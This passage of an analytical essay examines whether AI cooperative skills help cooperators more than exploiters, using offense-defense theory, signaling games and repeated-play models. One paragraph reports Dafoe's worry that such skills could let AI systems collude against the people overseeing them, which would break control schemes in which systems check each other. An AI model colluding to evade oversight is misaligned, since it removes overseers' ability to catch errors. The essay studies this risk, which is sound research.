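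A winning group also does not have to cooperate with other groups. An empire may organize its own citizens very well and live partly on tribute from its neighbors. The competition between groups that plausibly drove the growth of cooperation may have rewarded both cooperation inside a group and exploitation outside it.

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* offers a small parallel. It compares repeated play, competition between groups, and a combination of the two. The combination produced the most cooperation in two models. Qwen3's cooperation rate was 0.32, compared with 0.22 for repeated play and 0.23 for group competition. Phi4's was 0.43, compared with 0.21 and 0.13. But most of the increase came from agents cooperating with members of their own group. A third model, Cogito, did worse and seems not to have understood the game well enough. The experiment fits the theory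 that an external rival increases cooperation within a group, which benefits outsiders only if they are allowed to join.

The history would support asymmetric benefit better if the growth of cooperation had made exploitation less rewarding, as it probably did in some cases. A multicellular body survives partly because it restrains cells that multiply at the others' expense, and a state can punish thieves. But enforcement protects the cooperators in these cases, and a general improvement in social skill might not provide it.

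### The dual-use objection and replies to it

The three arguments presuppose that a rise in coercive skill is a tolerable side effect. Critics within the field are more worried about it. Cecilia Elena Tilli, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote in *Cooperative AI*, a post for newcomers, that the agenda's list of skills sounded dangerous to her at first and still does, because the same skills can be used for deception and extortion.

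Tilli replies that other people are developing these capabilities anyway, so cooperative AI researchers should put more weight on studying them and trying to steer their development than on advancing each skill. This is a good reason to study the skills but a weaker defense of funding their development. The Cooperative AI Foundation prioritizes improvements that would be unlikely without its support. It therefore has little reason to pay for a dangerous skill that others will develop anyway, and Tilli's reply doesn't apply to skills that others won't develop.

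A reader of Tilli's post suggested that some skills might be less dual-use than they look because they involve trade-offs. He guessed that the AI best at building trust probably can't also be the best at lying. If so, an exploiter would have to give up some skill at deception to become really trustworthy. But an exploiter may not need to be the best at either, since it can profit from being trusted just long enough to cheat once.

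The Foundation's course is more cautious than the 2020 agenda. It warns that an AI system with bad goals would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others, and advises great care with such skills until researchers are confident they can give AI systems the right goals. But social norms depend on punishment, as the course also notes, so withholding every coercive skill would make norms harder to enforce.

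One could instead try to make sure that the agents who receive these skills are cooperators. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests giving AI agents cooperative dispositions alongside cooperative capabilities. This would help a great deal if developers could do it for all agents, but the agents' owners may not want it. In his interview, Dafoe said that in a deal he would want his AI to represent him faithfully, not to be nice. He expected most people who use agents for bargaining to feel the same, so how pleasant agents are to users today tells us little about how they will treat each other in a negotiation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes how, if people can choose their agents' preferences before the agents bargain, each may choose a tougher agent than the last, until the agents destroy the surplus they were supposed to divide.

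Dafoe said in an interview that the hypothesis is "probably true", but that collusion could make the research backfire. Some plans for controlling advanced AI have several systems check each other's work, and these plans fail if the systems cooperate against the people in charge. Dafoe said this is probably one of the biggest downsides of the research program from a safety perspective.

He gave two reasons for going ahead. One was that investigating the downsides should itself be at the top of the agenda, so that researchers can judge different parts of cooperative AI separately. The other was that global coordination matters so much for the future that it is worth betting on more skilled AI systems. The bet is easier to defend for skills that help countries coordinate than for social skill in general. The case for it also depends on how much damage exploiters would do with the skills they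 gain.

Researchers still lack good ways to estimate that damage. The Cooperative AI Foundation has granted Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–2026 to develop practical measures of coercive capabilities in AI systems and model the risks at different levels of skill.

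## Offense-defense theory as a model for rating capabilities

Scholars of international relations have long tried to work out which weapons help attackers more than defenders. This work is known as offense-defense theory, and it covers how the relative ease of attack and defense affects war and arms races. The theory can also be used to think about skills that could help either exploiters or cooperators, although some of its problems carry over.

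### Jervis's four worlds

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) laid the foundations of the theory. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to make itself safer also make other states less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. A state that only wants to keep what it has, which Jervis calls a status-quo state, may therefore alarm its neighbors into arming against it.

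The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Suppose a state spends an extra $100 million on its army, and its neighbor can restore its own safety with $50 million of defenses. If each later response also costs half as much as the one before, the whole arms race costs $200 million. If each dollar instead took two dollars to offset, the responses would cost $200 million, $400 million, $800 million and so on, with no natural end.

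Jervis also asked whether it pays to strike first with the forces a state already has. In 1914, European leaders believed it did, so each side had a reason to attack before the other was ready. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

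The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fort can't cross a border, while heavy mobile artillery is especially useful for breaking through one. If the difference is clear, status-quo states can recognize each other by what they buy, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons that make attack possible. But the difference is often unclear. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive because they can't be used until enemy planes arrive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses over the battlefield.

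Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous, because even status-quo states behave like aggressors | States alarm each other but can all be fairly safe |
| **Weapons can be told apart** | Aggression is possible, but there is some warning | Doubly stable |

Robert Jervis thought that most of history came closest to a world where defense has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. Fortifications usually made attack harder than defense, but states backed them with armies and mobile guns that could also attack.

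### Measuring the balance

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) proposed measuring the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $1 billion and the attacker would need to spend $3 billion, the ratio is 3 to 1. A higher ratio is better for the defender.

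Defining the offense-defense ratio doesn't establish that technology determines it, or that it determines how often states fight. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that technology occasionally favors offense or defense, but that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. A reviewer of his book *War and the Engineers* thought he had mostly undermined the idea that new technology can change the fundamentals of political competition.

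The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thought the data clearly confirmed that wars are more common when conquest is easy. But James Fearon looked at European wars in a draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, and called the support for this claim "decidedly mixed".

This disagreement matters for AI because a skill can make exploitation harder without making it less common. Businesses may still choose aggressive agents out of habit or because they misjudge what works. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe warned more generally that efforts to steer technology can meet equal counterpressure from the rest of the system. He advised people to put their effort where the effect will last.

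Moving the balance toward defense may not make states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper from GovAI, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because they arm heavily and any wars are large. When offense has a high advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less destructive.

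Something similar could happen to AI agents. If exploitation is very easy, cooperators may skip precautions and accept some losses. A skill that makes exploitation somewhat harder could lead them to put a lot of resources into precautions that still often fail. The skill would then favor cooperators as measured by a cost ratio, but lower total welfare.

### How the balance changes as both sides improve

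A single ratio can also hide the effect of how much each side invests. If a defender builds a wall along half its border, an attacker can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this effect in models of ground invasions and cyberattacks.

Their cyberattack model concerns software flaws that the developers don't know about. Attackers look for flaws to exploit, and developers look for the same flaws to patch. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *x*. The attacker finds a flaw that the developer misses with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so the average number of usable flaws is

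10x(1 − x)

The average number of usable flaws is 0.9 when *x* is 0.1, because the attacker finds only one flaw on average and the developer usually misses it. It rises to 2.5 when *x* is 0.5. When *x* is 0.9, the attacker finds nine flaws on average, but the developer has patched most of them, so the number of usable flaws falls back to 0.9. Better searching therefore helps attackers until *x* reaches 0.5 and helps developers after that.

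The reversal depends on both sides improving together. If the attacker stays at 0.1 while the developer improves from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of usable flaws falls immediately, from 0.9 to 0.5. The outcome also depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Two identical search tools might find exactly the same flaws, leaving the attacker with nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, which would favor defense. AI agents built on the same model might also do this, for similar reasons.

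Some conflicts don't reverse like this. In a simple model of missile defense, a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If interceptors work 80 percent of the time and every missile that gets past them hits, two of ten missiles hit the ship. With a hundred missiles and a hundred interceptors, twenty hit. The ship could reverse the trend only by filling the air with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defense wins at high levels of investment only if the defender can cover nearly every route of attack.

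Publishing research raises the same issue. Open source code helps attackers find flaws, but it also helps developers find and fix them. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe described the evidence on which side gains more as inconclusive. Their model gives one reason there may be no general answer. The same publication could help attackers when both sides are poor at finding flaws and help developers when both are good at it.

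### Translating the theory to cooperative skills

The main terms have fairly natural counterparts among AI agents:

| Offense-defense theory | Cooperative capabilities |
|---|---|
| Attack | An exploiter's attempt to gain by deception, threats or breaking a deal |
| Defense | What a cooperator does to prevent this or limit the loss |
| Cost ratio | What the exploiter must spend to succeed, divided by what the cooperator has spent on protection |
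| Distinguishability | Whether a skill that protects its user is different from one that helps exploit others |

On this scheme, a skill favors cooperators if it raises the cost ratio at the level of skill agents have. Distinguishability affects how safely a developer can release the skill, because an exploiter that acquires a purely protective skill becomes harder to cheat but no better at cheating.

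In escrow, a third party holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Skill at using escrow protects both sides cheaply and has little use in attack, so it probably belongs in Jervis's doubly stable world. Skill at finding a partner's weak points may belong in his doubly dangerous world. Checking documents is almost purely protective, but exploiters still have the advantage if convincing forgeries cost almost nothing. Skill at drafting contracts can protect or trap, though cooperators may have the advantage where courts throw out unfair terms. These are guesses about typical settings, and a change in the price of forgeries or the quality of the courts could move a skill from one world to another.

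The theory applies less well to what AI agents can learn about each other. States can count their neighbors' tanks, but a mill can't inspect the bakery's AI agent to see which skills it has. Even if protective and exploitative skills are completely different, cooperators may not be able to recognize each other by their skills.

### An example: screening partners

Screening means judging before a deal whether the other side is likely to cheat. Suppose there are ten ways for a dishonest mill to get past a bakery's checks, such as forging a reference or trading under a new name after bad reviews. The mill's agent thinks of each one with probability *x*, and the bakery's agent blocks each one with the same probability. The average number of ways that the mill's agent finds and the bakery's agent fails to block is then 10*x*(1 − *x*), as with the software flaws.

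But a dishonest mill needs only one way through. If the ten are independent, the chance that it has at least one is

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰

| Skill of both agents (*x*) | Average ways through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 61% |
| **0.5** | 2.5 | 94% |
| **0.9** | 0.9 | 61% |
| **0.99** | 0.1 | 9% |

Moving both agents from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the bakery no safer than at the start, and much less safe in between. Most of the benefit comes at the end, when the bakery's agent can block almost everything. An experiment with mediocre agents could therefore show that screening skill favors exploiters, while one with excellent agents could show the opposite.

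Screening also looks less defensive in practice. To check that the mill can deliver, the bakery's agent might ask for its stock records. Those records could also reveal that the mill has to empty a silo by Friday, which an exploiter would want to know, so the mill may refuse to share them even if the bakery is honest. This is a small security dilemma, in which the bakery's attempt to protect itself makes the mill less safe. Exploiters can also screen for victims, for instance by looking for bakeries that never check their invoices.

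Some ways of screening reduce the problem. An independent auditor could inspect the records and report only whether the mill can fill the order. This would protect the bakery without giving it information it could use against the mill, much as a state might build a fort instead of buying tanks.

### Where the comparison fails

Defense preserves something that already exists, but cooperation creates something new, so turning away every partner forfeits the benefits of cooperating. For example, a bakery that rejects every supplier avoids being cheated by one but has no flour to bake with. Any rating of screening therefore has to count the honest partners it turns away as well as the exploiters it stops.

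The value of the deal also limits how much the bakery should spend on protection. Suppose an honest deal gives the bakery 3 points, cheating would give the mill 5, and refusing to trade gives both nothing. For every point the bakery spends on checks, a dishonest mill must spend *k* points to get past them. The mill no longer gains from cheating once the bakery has spent 5/*k* points.

If *k* is 5, the bakery needs to spend only 1 point and keeps 2 from an honest deal. If *k* is 1.25, it has to spend 4 points, which is more than the deal is worth. The cost ratio still favors the bakery, since the mill has to outspend it to cheat, but the bakery would do better not to trade. Full protection is worthwhile only if *k* is above 5/3. A skill that raised the value of an honest deal from 3 points to 6, without making cheating more profitable, would make trade worthwhile again while leaving the cost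 ratio unchanged.

A cost ratio also requires each side to be either the attacker or the defender, but an agent in a negotiation can be both at once. The bakery's agent might search a draft contract for loopholes, then close the ones that hurt the bakery and keep the ones that hurt the mill, whereas a cooperator would close both. So we can't use the ratio to determine who benefits from a skill without assuming how each agent will use it.

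Finally, the theory has an attacker and a defender but no outsiders. Suppose two mills that fix the price of flour want to bring in a third, and they screen it to make sure it won't secretly undercut them. Better screening would count as a defensive improvement because it makes the group harder to cheat, but it would also help the mills keep the price high for buyers.

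## Signaling models and the separation of cooperators from exploiters

In screening, the bakery has to find out which mills are honest. An honest mill can also try to prove its honesty, which economists call signaling. The mill knows whether it means to keep a deal, and the bakery tries to infer this from what the mill does. Better signaling might help cooperators show that they deserve trust, but it might also help exploiters pass as cooperators.

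*Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the theory, covers three kinds of signal, which differ in what stops a liar from sending them. Nothing stops a liar from using cheap talk, such as a supplier's email promising a bakery on-time delivery, because it is free and the bakery can't check it. A costly signal, such as a warranty on every sack, works if it would cost a liar too much to send. Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a liar doesn't have, such as delivery records that an auditor has certified.

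### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence developed the standard signaling model in the 1970s. In his model, employers can't observe a worker's ability, but they can observe education. Able workers find education easier, so they get more of it than less able workers think worthwhile, and employers pay them more.

Trust can work the same way. Suppose a bakery's trust is worth 4 points to any mill. A warranty costs an honest mill 2 points and a dishonest one 5, because the dishonest mill sells more bad flour and has to pay more claims. An honest mill gains 2 points by offering the warranty. A dishonest mill would lose 1 point, so it offers none, and the bakery can tell the two apart. In general, a signal separates cooperators from exploiters if

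c < v < e

where *v* is the value of trust, *c* is what the signal costs a cooperator, and *e* is what it costs an exploiter.

Suppose all the mills get AI agents that make warranties 40 percent cheaper to run. The cost falls to 1.2 points for honest mills and 3 for dishonest ones. Both are less than 4, so dishonest mills offer warranties too and make 1 point each. Any cut of more than 20 percent has this effect, because it brings a dishonest mill's cost below 4. Suppose also that half the mills are dishonest, and that the bakery gains 3 points from trusting an honest mill but loses 5 from trusting a dishonest one. If it trusts every mill that offers a warranty, it loses 1 point on average. It therefore has good reason to stop, and honest mills then lose the trust their warranties used to earn.

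The bakery could instead ask for longer warranties. Suppose the original warranty lasted a year and a warranty's cost is proportional to its length. Before the agents arrived, a warranty of just under ten months was enough to deter dishonest mills, because it cost them 4 points. It cost honest mills 1.6. Afterward, a warranty has to last sixteen months to cost dishonest mills 4 points, and it still costs honest mills 1.6. Honest mills are no better off, even though each month of warranty costs much less.

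With an adjustable signal, an honest mill always pays *v* × *c*/*e*, so it benefits only from a skill that lowers *c* relative to *e*. Better quality control would do this if dishonest mills ship bad flour on purpose. Skill at disputing customers' claims would do the opposite, because dishonest mills face more claims.

Even a signal that works perfectly can be wasteful. Sobel points out that everyone except the lowest type spends more on the signal than they would if the receiver already knew their type. This extra spending depends on whether low types exist, not on how many there are. The table below shows average payoffs with the original warranty. Without warranties, the bakery trusts every mill if doing so is profitable on average and otherwise trusts none.

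| | Honest mill | Dishonest mill | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half dishonest, no warranties** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Half dishonest, warranties** | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **1% dishonest, no warranties** | 4 | 4 | 2.92 |
| **1% dishonest, warranties** | 2 | 0 | 2.97 |

If half the mills are dishonest, warranties pass on both the gap and welfare readings. If only one in a hundred is dishonest, honest mills lose 2 points and dishonest mills lose 4, so warranties pass only on the gap reading. Sobel grants that when low types (here, dishonest mills) are very rare, it may be more plausible that nobody tries to stand out. But honest mills could still have to offer warranties if bakeries assume that any mill without one is dishonest.

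### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is as easy for exploiters as for cooperators, so it can't meet Spence's condition. It can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who is applying to a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If she prefers the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, because it pays more, the firm learns nothing from her claim to have high ability. Honest and dishonest mills both want to be trusted, so a mill's claim to be honest is uninformative for the same reason.

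Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for promises. A promise is self-signaling if only a speaker who intends to keep it would want the listener to believe it. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who plans to defect also wants its partner to cooperate, so it too wants the promise to be believed. And a player whose partner believes the promise still does better by breaking it.

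Free signals can separate people who want different things. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, examined millions of online bargaining interactions. Items priced in multiples of $100 attracted offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Sellers in a hurry accept lower offers for a better chance of selling, while patient sellers would rather not look hurried, so neither group has a reason to imitate the other. However, buyers learn only how eager a seller is and still can't tell whether the seller is honest.

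In many negotiations, the parties' interests overlap but don't fully match. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that talk can still be informative in such cases if it is vague. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected the proof of one of the paper's theorems but confirmed the result. Suppose a mill knows how much flour the bakery should buy before prices rise. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 tonnes, and both sides know that the mill wants the bakery to order 1 tonne more than that. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the order it wants.

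The mill can't credibly name an exact amount. It would always add a tonne, and if the bakery subtracted a tonne to compensate, the mill would add two. But it can credibly say "a little" when the right amount is below 3 tonnes and "a lot" when it is above. The bakery then orders 1.5 or 6.5 tonnes, the middle of each range. If the right amount is 2 tonnes, the mill would like an order of 3, but it still truthfully says "a little" because 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is.

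The boundary is the point *x* at which the mill is indifferent between the two orders. If the mill's bias is *b* tonnes, its preferred order at that point must lie halfway between them:

x + b = ½ [x/2 + (x + 10)/2]

This gives x = 5 − 2b, which is 3 when *b* is 1. When *b* reaches 2.5, the boundary falls to zero and talk becomes useless.

| Mill's bias (tonnes) | Most messages possible | Bakery's average loss | Gain to each side from talking |
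|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | No limit | 0 | 8.33 |
| **0.5** | 3 | 1.59 | 6.74 |
| **1** | 2 | 3.08 | 5.25 |
| **2** | 2 | 6.08 | 2.25 |
| **2.5 or more** | 1 | 8.33 | 0 |

### Whether ignoring cheap talk is protection enough

Dafoe and colleagues gave the listener's freedom to ignore cheap talk as a reason to think it favors cooperators. Farrell and Rabin's analysis supports the premise, since treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rational play. The table partly supports the conclusion. Talking never makes the bakery worse off, and it helps most when the two sides want similar things. But the biased mill gains exactly as much from each conversation as the bakery does, so talk favors cooperators on the welfare reading but favors neither side on the gap reading.

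These results assume that the bakery knows how biased the mill is. If the mill wants 4 tonnes too many, a well-informed bakery ignores it and has an average loss of 8.33. A gullible bakery that orders whatever the mill names, up to 10 tonnes, has an average loss of 11.73, while the mill's loss falls from 24.33 to 2.13. But if the mill's bias is only 1 tonne, a gullible bakery does better than a suspicious one, with an average loss of 0.93 compared with 3.08.

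Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory predicts. Listeners may therefore rely more on speakers' honesty than on their own skepticism, which would leave them vulnerable to an AI agent that lies whenever lying benefits it.

Having other listeners can also keep a speaker honest. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience may either discipline what a speaker tells the first or undermine it. For example, a mill might want the bakery to think that flour is scarce and its bank to think that its silos are full. It can't make both claims in one public statement, but an agent that talks to thousands of partners in private can tell each something different.

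Talk between two parties can harm outsiders, who can't protect themselves by ignoring it. Farrell and Rabin discuss a firm that proposes to a rival that both cut output to raise prices. The proposal isn't self-signaling, since the firm would like its rival to cut output even if it planned to cheat. That gives the rival a reason to disregard the proposal, but Farrell and Rabin note that antitrust law disapproves of such talk and that experimental evidence generally supports the law. If two mills make this agreement and keep to it, bakeries pay higher prices even though they took no part in the conversation.

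### The secret handshake

Free signals can also help cooperators find each other. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson showed how a few agents with a new signal could move a population from a bad convention to a better one. His argument applies to games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some of which have higher payoffs than others. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives can't displace it once everyone uses it.

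In Farrell and Rabin's version of the stag hunt, two hunters who both go after a stag get 9 points each, and two who both go after rabbits get 7 each. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing, so a lone stag hunter in a population of rabbit hunters gets nothing. But suppose 1 percent of the population starts using a secret handshake, hunting stag with anyone who returns it and rabbits with everyone else. They average 7.02 points while the others get 7, so they spread until everyone hunts stag. An imitator that gives the handshake but still hunts rabbits does worse than the handshakers, getting 8 points in a population where they get 9.

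Imitators of the handshake do gain in the prisoner's dilemma. Handshakers can invade a population of defectors in the same way, averaging 1.02 points to the defectors' 1. But once everyone uses the handshake, an imitator that gives it and then defects gets 5 points while the others get 3. If a share *h* of the population are handshakers and the rest are imitators, handshakers average 3*h* and imitators 1 + 4*h*. Imitators are always ahead by 1 + *h*, so they take over and cooperation ends. The handshake protects cooperators where they need a partner's help to do well, but not where partners gain by cheating them.

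Cooperators could restart the process with a new handshake if some signal is still unused. Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) study this kind of setting, in which signals and cooperation evolve together, in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*. A larger stock of signals should give cooperators more chances to restart. It should also slow down imitators that find signals by chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two signals but only 1% of the time with a hundred. But an AI exploiter that can read the cooperators' messages doesn't have to guess, so a large stock of signals may protect cooperators only briefly.

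Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum*, found that signaling promotes collective action specifically when coordination is most needed. In Salahshour (2019), *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation*, costly signals and costly cooperation evolve together because others respond to the signals by cooperating. Neither result implies that better signaling always helps cooperators, because an exploiter who gets better at imitating cooperators' signals has also improved at signaling.

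Software agents might be able to identify each other as cooperators in a way that no exploiter can abuse. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes agents that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is safe from imitators, because an exploiter that copied the whole program would also cooperate with its copies. But the scheme is fragile, because two cooperative programs with slightly different code would defect against each other.

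A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When the program plays a copy of itself, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, and the others copy that move. This approach still requires some assurance that the code the program reads is the code its opponent will run.

### Verifiable disclosure

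Suppose each mill had between zero and three late deliveries last year and can show certified records for free. A mill with no late deliveries shows its records. Bakeries then infer that any mill keeping quiet had at least one, so a mill with exactly one shows its records to avoid looking worse. Mills with two then do the same, so bakeries can infer that any mill still keeping quiet had three. Economists call this unraveling. Bakeries learn as much as they would from a perfect costly signal, but honest mills don't have to pay for one.

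Skill at producing and checking such evidence therefore looks like a better candidate for asymmetric benefit than signaling skill in general. But not everything can be proved. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays at least as well as her performance but not that she can't play better. Similarly, an AI agent could demonstrate that it can draft a fair contract but would struggle to prove that it can't deceive.

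The strongest reason to want better disclosure is that private information can cause conflict. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, list it among the main reasons rational agents might end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off, along with miscoordination and the inability to make binding commitments. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that private information is especially likely to cause conflict between people and advanced AI systems, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

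For example, suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 points, and a war would take 10 points from each, whoever wins. Country B would win 70 percent of the time if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, so it expects 60 points from war if strong and 20 if weak. Country A thinks there is a one in four chance that B is strong, and can make a single offer. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak and expects 20 from the war that follows when B is strong, for an average of 65. So A makes the low offer and risks a war that would waste 20 points.

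If a strong B could prove its strength, A would offer 60 and they wouldn't fight. But *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers a similar case in which inspectors who assess B's army would also discover its weak point. B then refuses the inspection for fear of a sneak attack, and war can still happen. The paper proposes conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its secrets only if A has already bound itself to act on them as agreed. It proves that agents with this ability can always reach an efficient outcome.

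Clifton and colleagues nevertheless doubt that every step toward perfect disclosure and commitment would reduce the losses from conflict. More credible commitments, for instance, could encourage agents to make threats more often, and some of those threats would end in fights. Avoiding a fight also doesn't guarantee that both sides benefit. When B proves its strength in the example above, the 20 points saved by settling all go to A, because B gets 60 either way. If A is the exploiter, better disclosure prevents the fight but still fails on the gap reading.

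## Recognition, memory and reputation in models of repeated play

A mill that can't prove its honesty in advance can still earn a bakery's trust by delivering good flour every week. The bakery keeps buying only while the flour is good. A reciprocator is a cooperator that, like the bakery, cooperates only with those who have cooperated before, although it usually gives newcomers a chance.

Reciprocators use three skills. The bakery's agent has to recognize the mill when it comes back and remember how the last delivery turned out. If the two have never traded, it has to learn how the mill treated other bakeries. These skills look like good candidates for asymmetric benefit, because an exploiter does best among partners who don't know what it has done.

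### How long a relationship has to last

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability δ that they play another. One is a strict reciprocator, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. A partner that always cooperates earns R every round, or R/(1 − δ) in total on average. A partner that always defects earns T once and P in every later round. Cooperating pays at least as well if

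R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold continuation probability is 2/4, or 0.5. At that probability, a relationship lasts two rounds on average.

This assumes that the reciprocator always recognizes a partner that has cheated it. Suppose instead that it does so with probability *r* in each later round, and otherwise takes the cheat for a newcomer and cooperates. The condition becomes

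δr ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If *r* is zero, the left side is zero and no relationship is long enough to deter cheating. If *r* is 0.4, even a relationship that is certain to continue does not deter it. Forgetting a partner has the same effect as failing to recognize them, so *r* can represent both skills.

To see who benefits, suppose δ is 0.8, so that relationships last five rounds on average, and that half the agents are cooperators and half are exploiters that always defect. The table shows average earnings over a relationship.

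| | Cooperators | Exploiters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No recognition** | 7.5 | 15 | 11.25 |
| **Recognition after the first round** | 9.5 | 7 | 8.25 |

As with perfect recognition, cooperators gain, exploiters lose, and average welfare falls until the mix of agents changes. But each exploiter can now exploit every partner once. Reciprocators therefore come out ahead only when there are enough of them, which with these numbers means more than a seventh of the population.

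### Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

In two tournaments published in 1980, Axelrod tested which strategies do well in repeated play. He invited researchers to submit programs and received 14 for the first tournament and 62 for the second, whose entrants knew the results of the first. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, won both. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, cites Axelrod's principle, drawn from these results, of never being the first to defect.

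Tit-for-tat can't outscore its partner, because it defects only after the partner has. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses 204 to 199. But tournaments rank programs by total points, and two copies of tit-for-tat playing each other earn 600 each. The tournaments also gave every program perfect recognition and an accurate record of the match, so the results show what an agent can do with these skills but not how much worse it would do without them.

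*Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* tests this more directly by making agents forget some of their partners' last moves. A strategy that relies on what partners did to others then replaces tit-for-tat as the dominant strategy.

Mistakes can disrupt cooperation even when memory is perfect. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in 1993 that a rule called win-stay, lose-shift outperformed tit-for-tat in simulations of evolving populations whose members occasionally made mistakes. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* defines the rule as repeating one's move after mutual cooperation or a successful defection,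 and switching otherwise. If two players follow this rule and one defects by accident, the other switches to defection while the first keeps defecting. Mutual defection then makes both switch, and cooperation resumes.

The same rule exploits agents that always cooperate. If a win-stay, lose-shift player accidentally defects against one, it earns 5 points, counts this as a win, and keeps defecting. The rule is also a weak deterrent. Against a permanent defector, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation.

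### Longer memory

Remembering one more round can make a strategy harder to exploit. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied a family of strategies that includes win-stay, lose-shift. The two-round version cooperates only if the players' moves matched in each of the last two rounds. Against it, a permanent defector earns 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.33, which is less than it would earn from mutual cooperation. In their simulations, cooperation evolved more readily when players remembered two rounds instead of one. But when players remembered only how often a partner had cooperated, and not when, a longer memory didn't increase cooperation.

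Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin varied memory and group size in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (2016). They found that longer memories create more ways to keep cooperation stable, especially in small groups. Longer memories often evolved even when they carried a penalty.

An exploiter may not profit from remembering more than its victim. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies "partner" strategies, which never defect first and make full cooperation the other player's most profitable response. Such a strategy can work against an opponent with a longer memory even if it reacts to only the last few moves. In the paper's simulations, longer memory also tended to promote cooperation, most clearly when players used the exact sequence of moves.

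However, agents may not choose the memory that would be best for everyone. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) models competition between players with different memory capacities. The more complex strategies often lost to simpler ones, even though everyone did best when all players used the complex ones. Longer memory can therefore qualify as beneficial when judged by welfare, even while selection works against the agents that have it.

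### Reputation

The bakery can't rely on memory with a partner it has never met, so it needs indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, a donor in each round can give up a payoff *c* so that a recipient gains a larger benefit *b*. Helping raises the donor's "image score" and refusing lowers it, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough.

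Suppose a mill refuses to help, and that it will later need help itself. Refusing saves it *c*. If the next donor knows its record, which happens with probability *q*, the mill loses *b*. Helping is therefore worthwhile if

qb > c, or q > c/b

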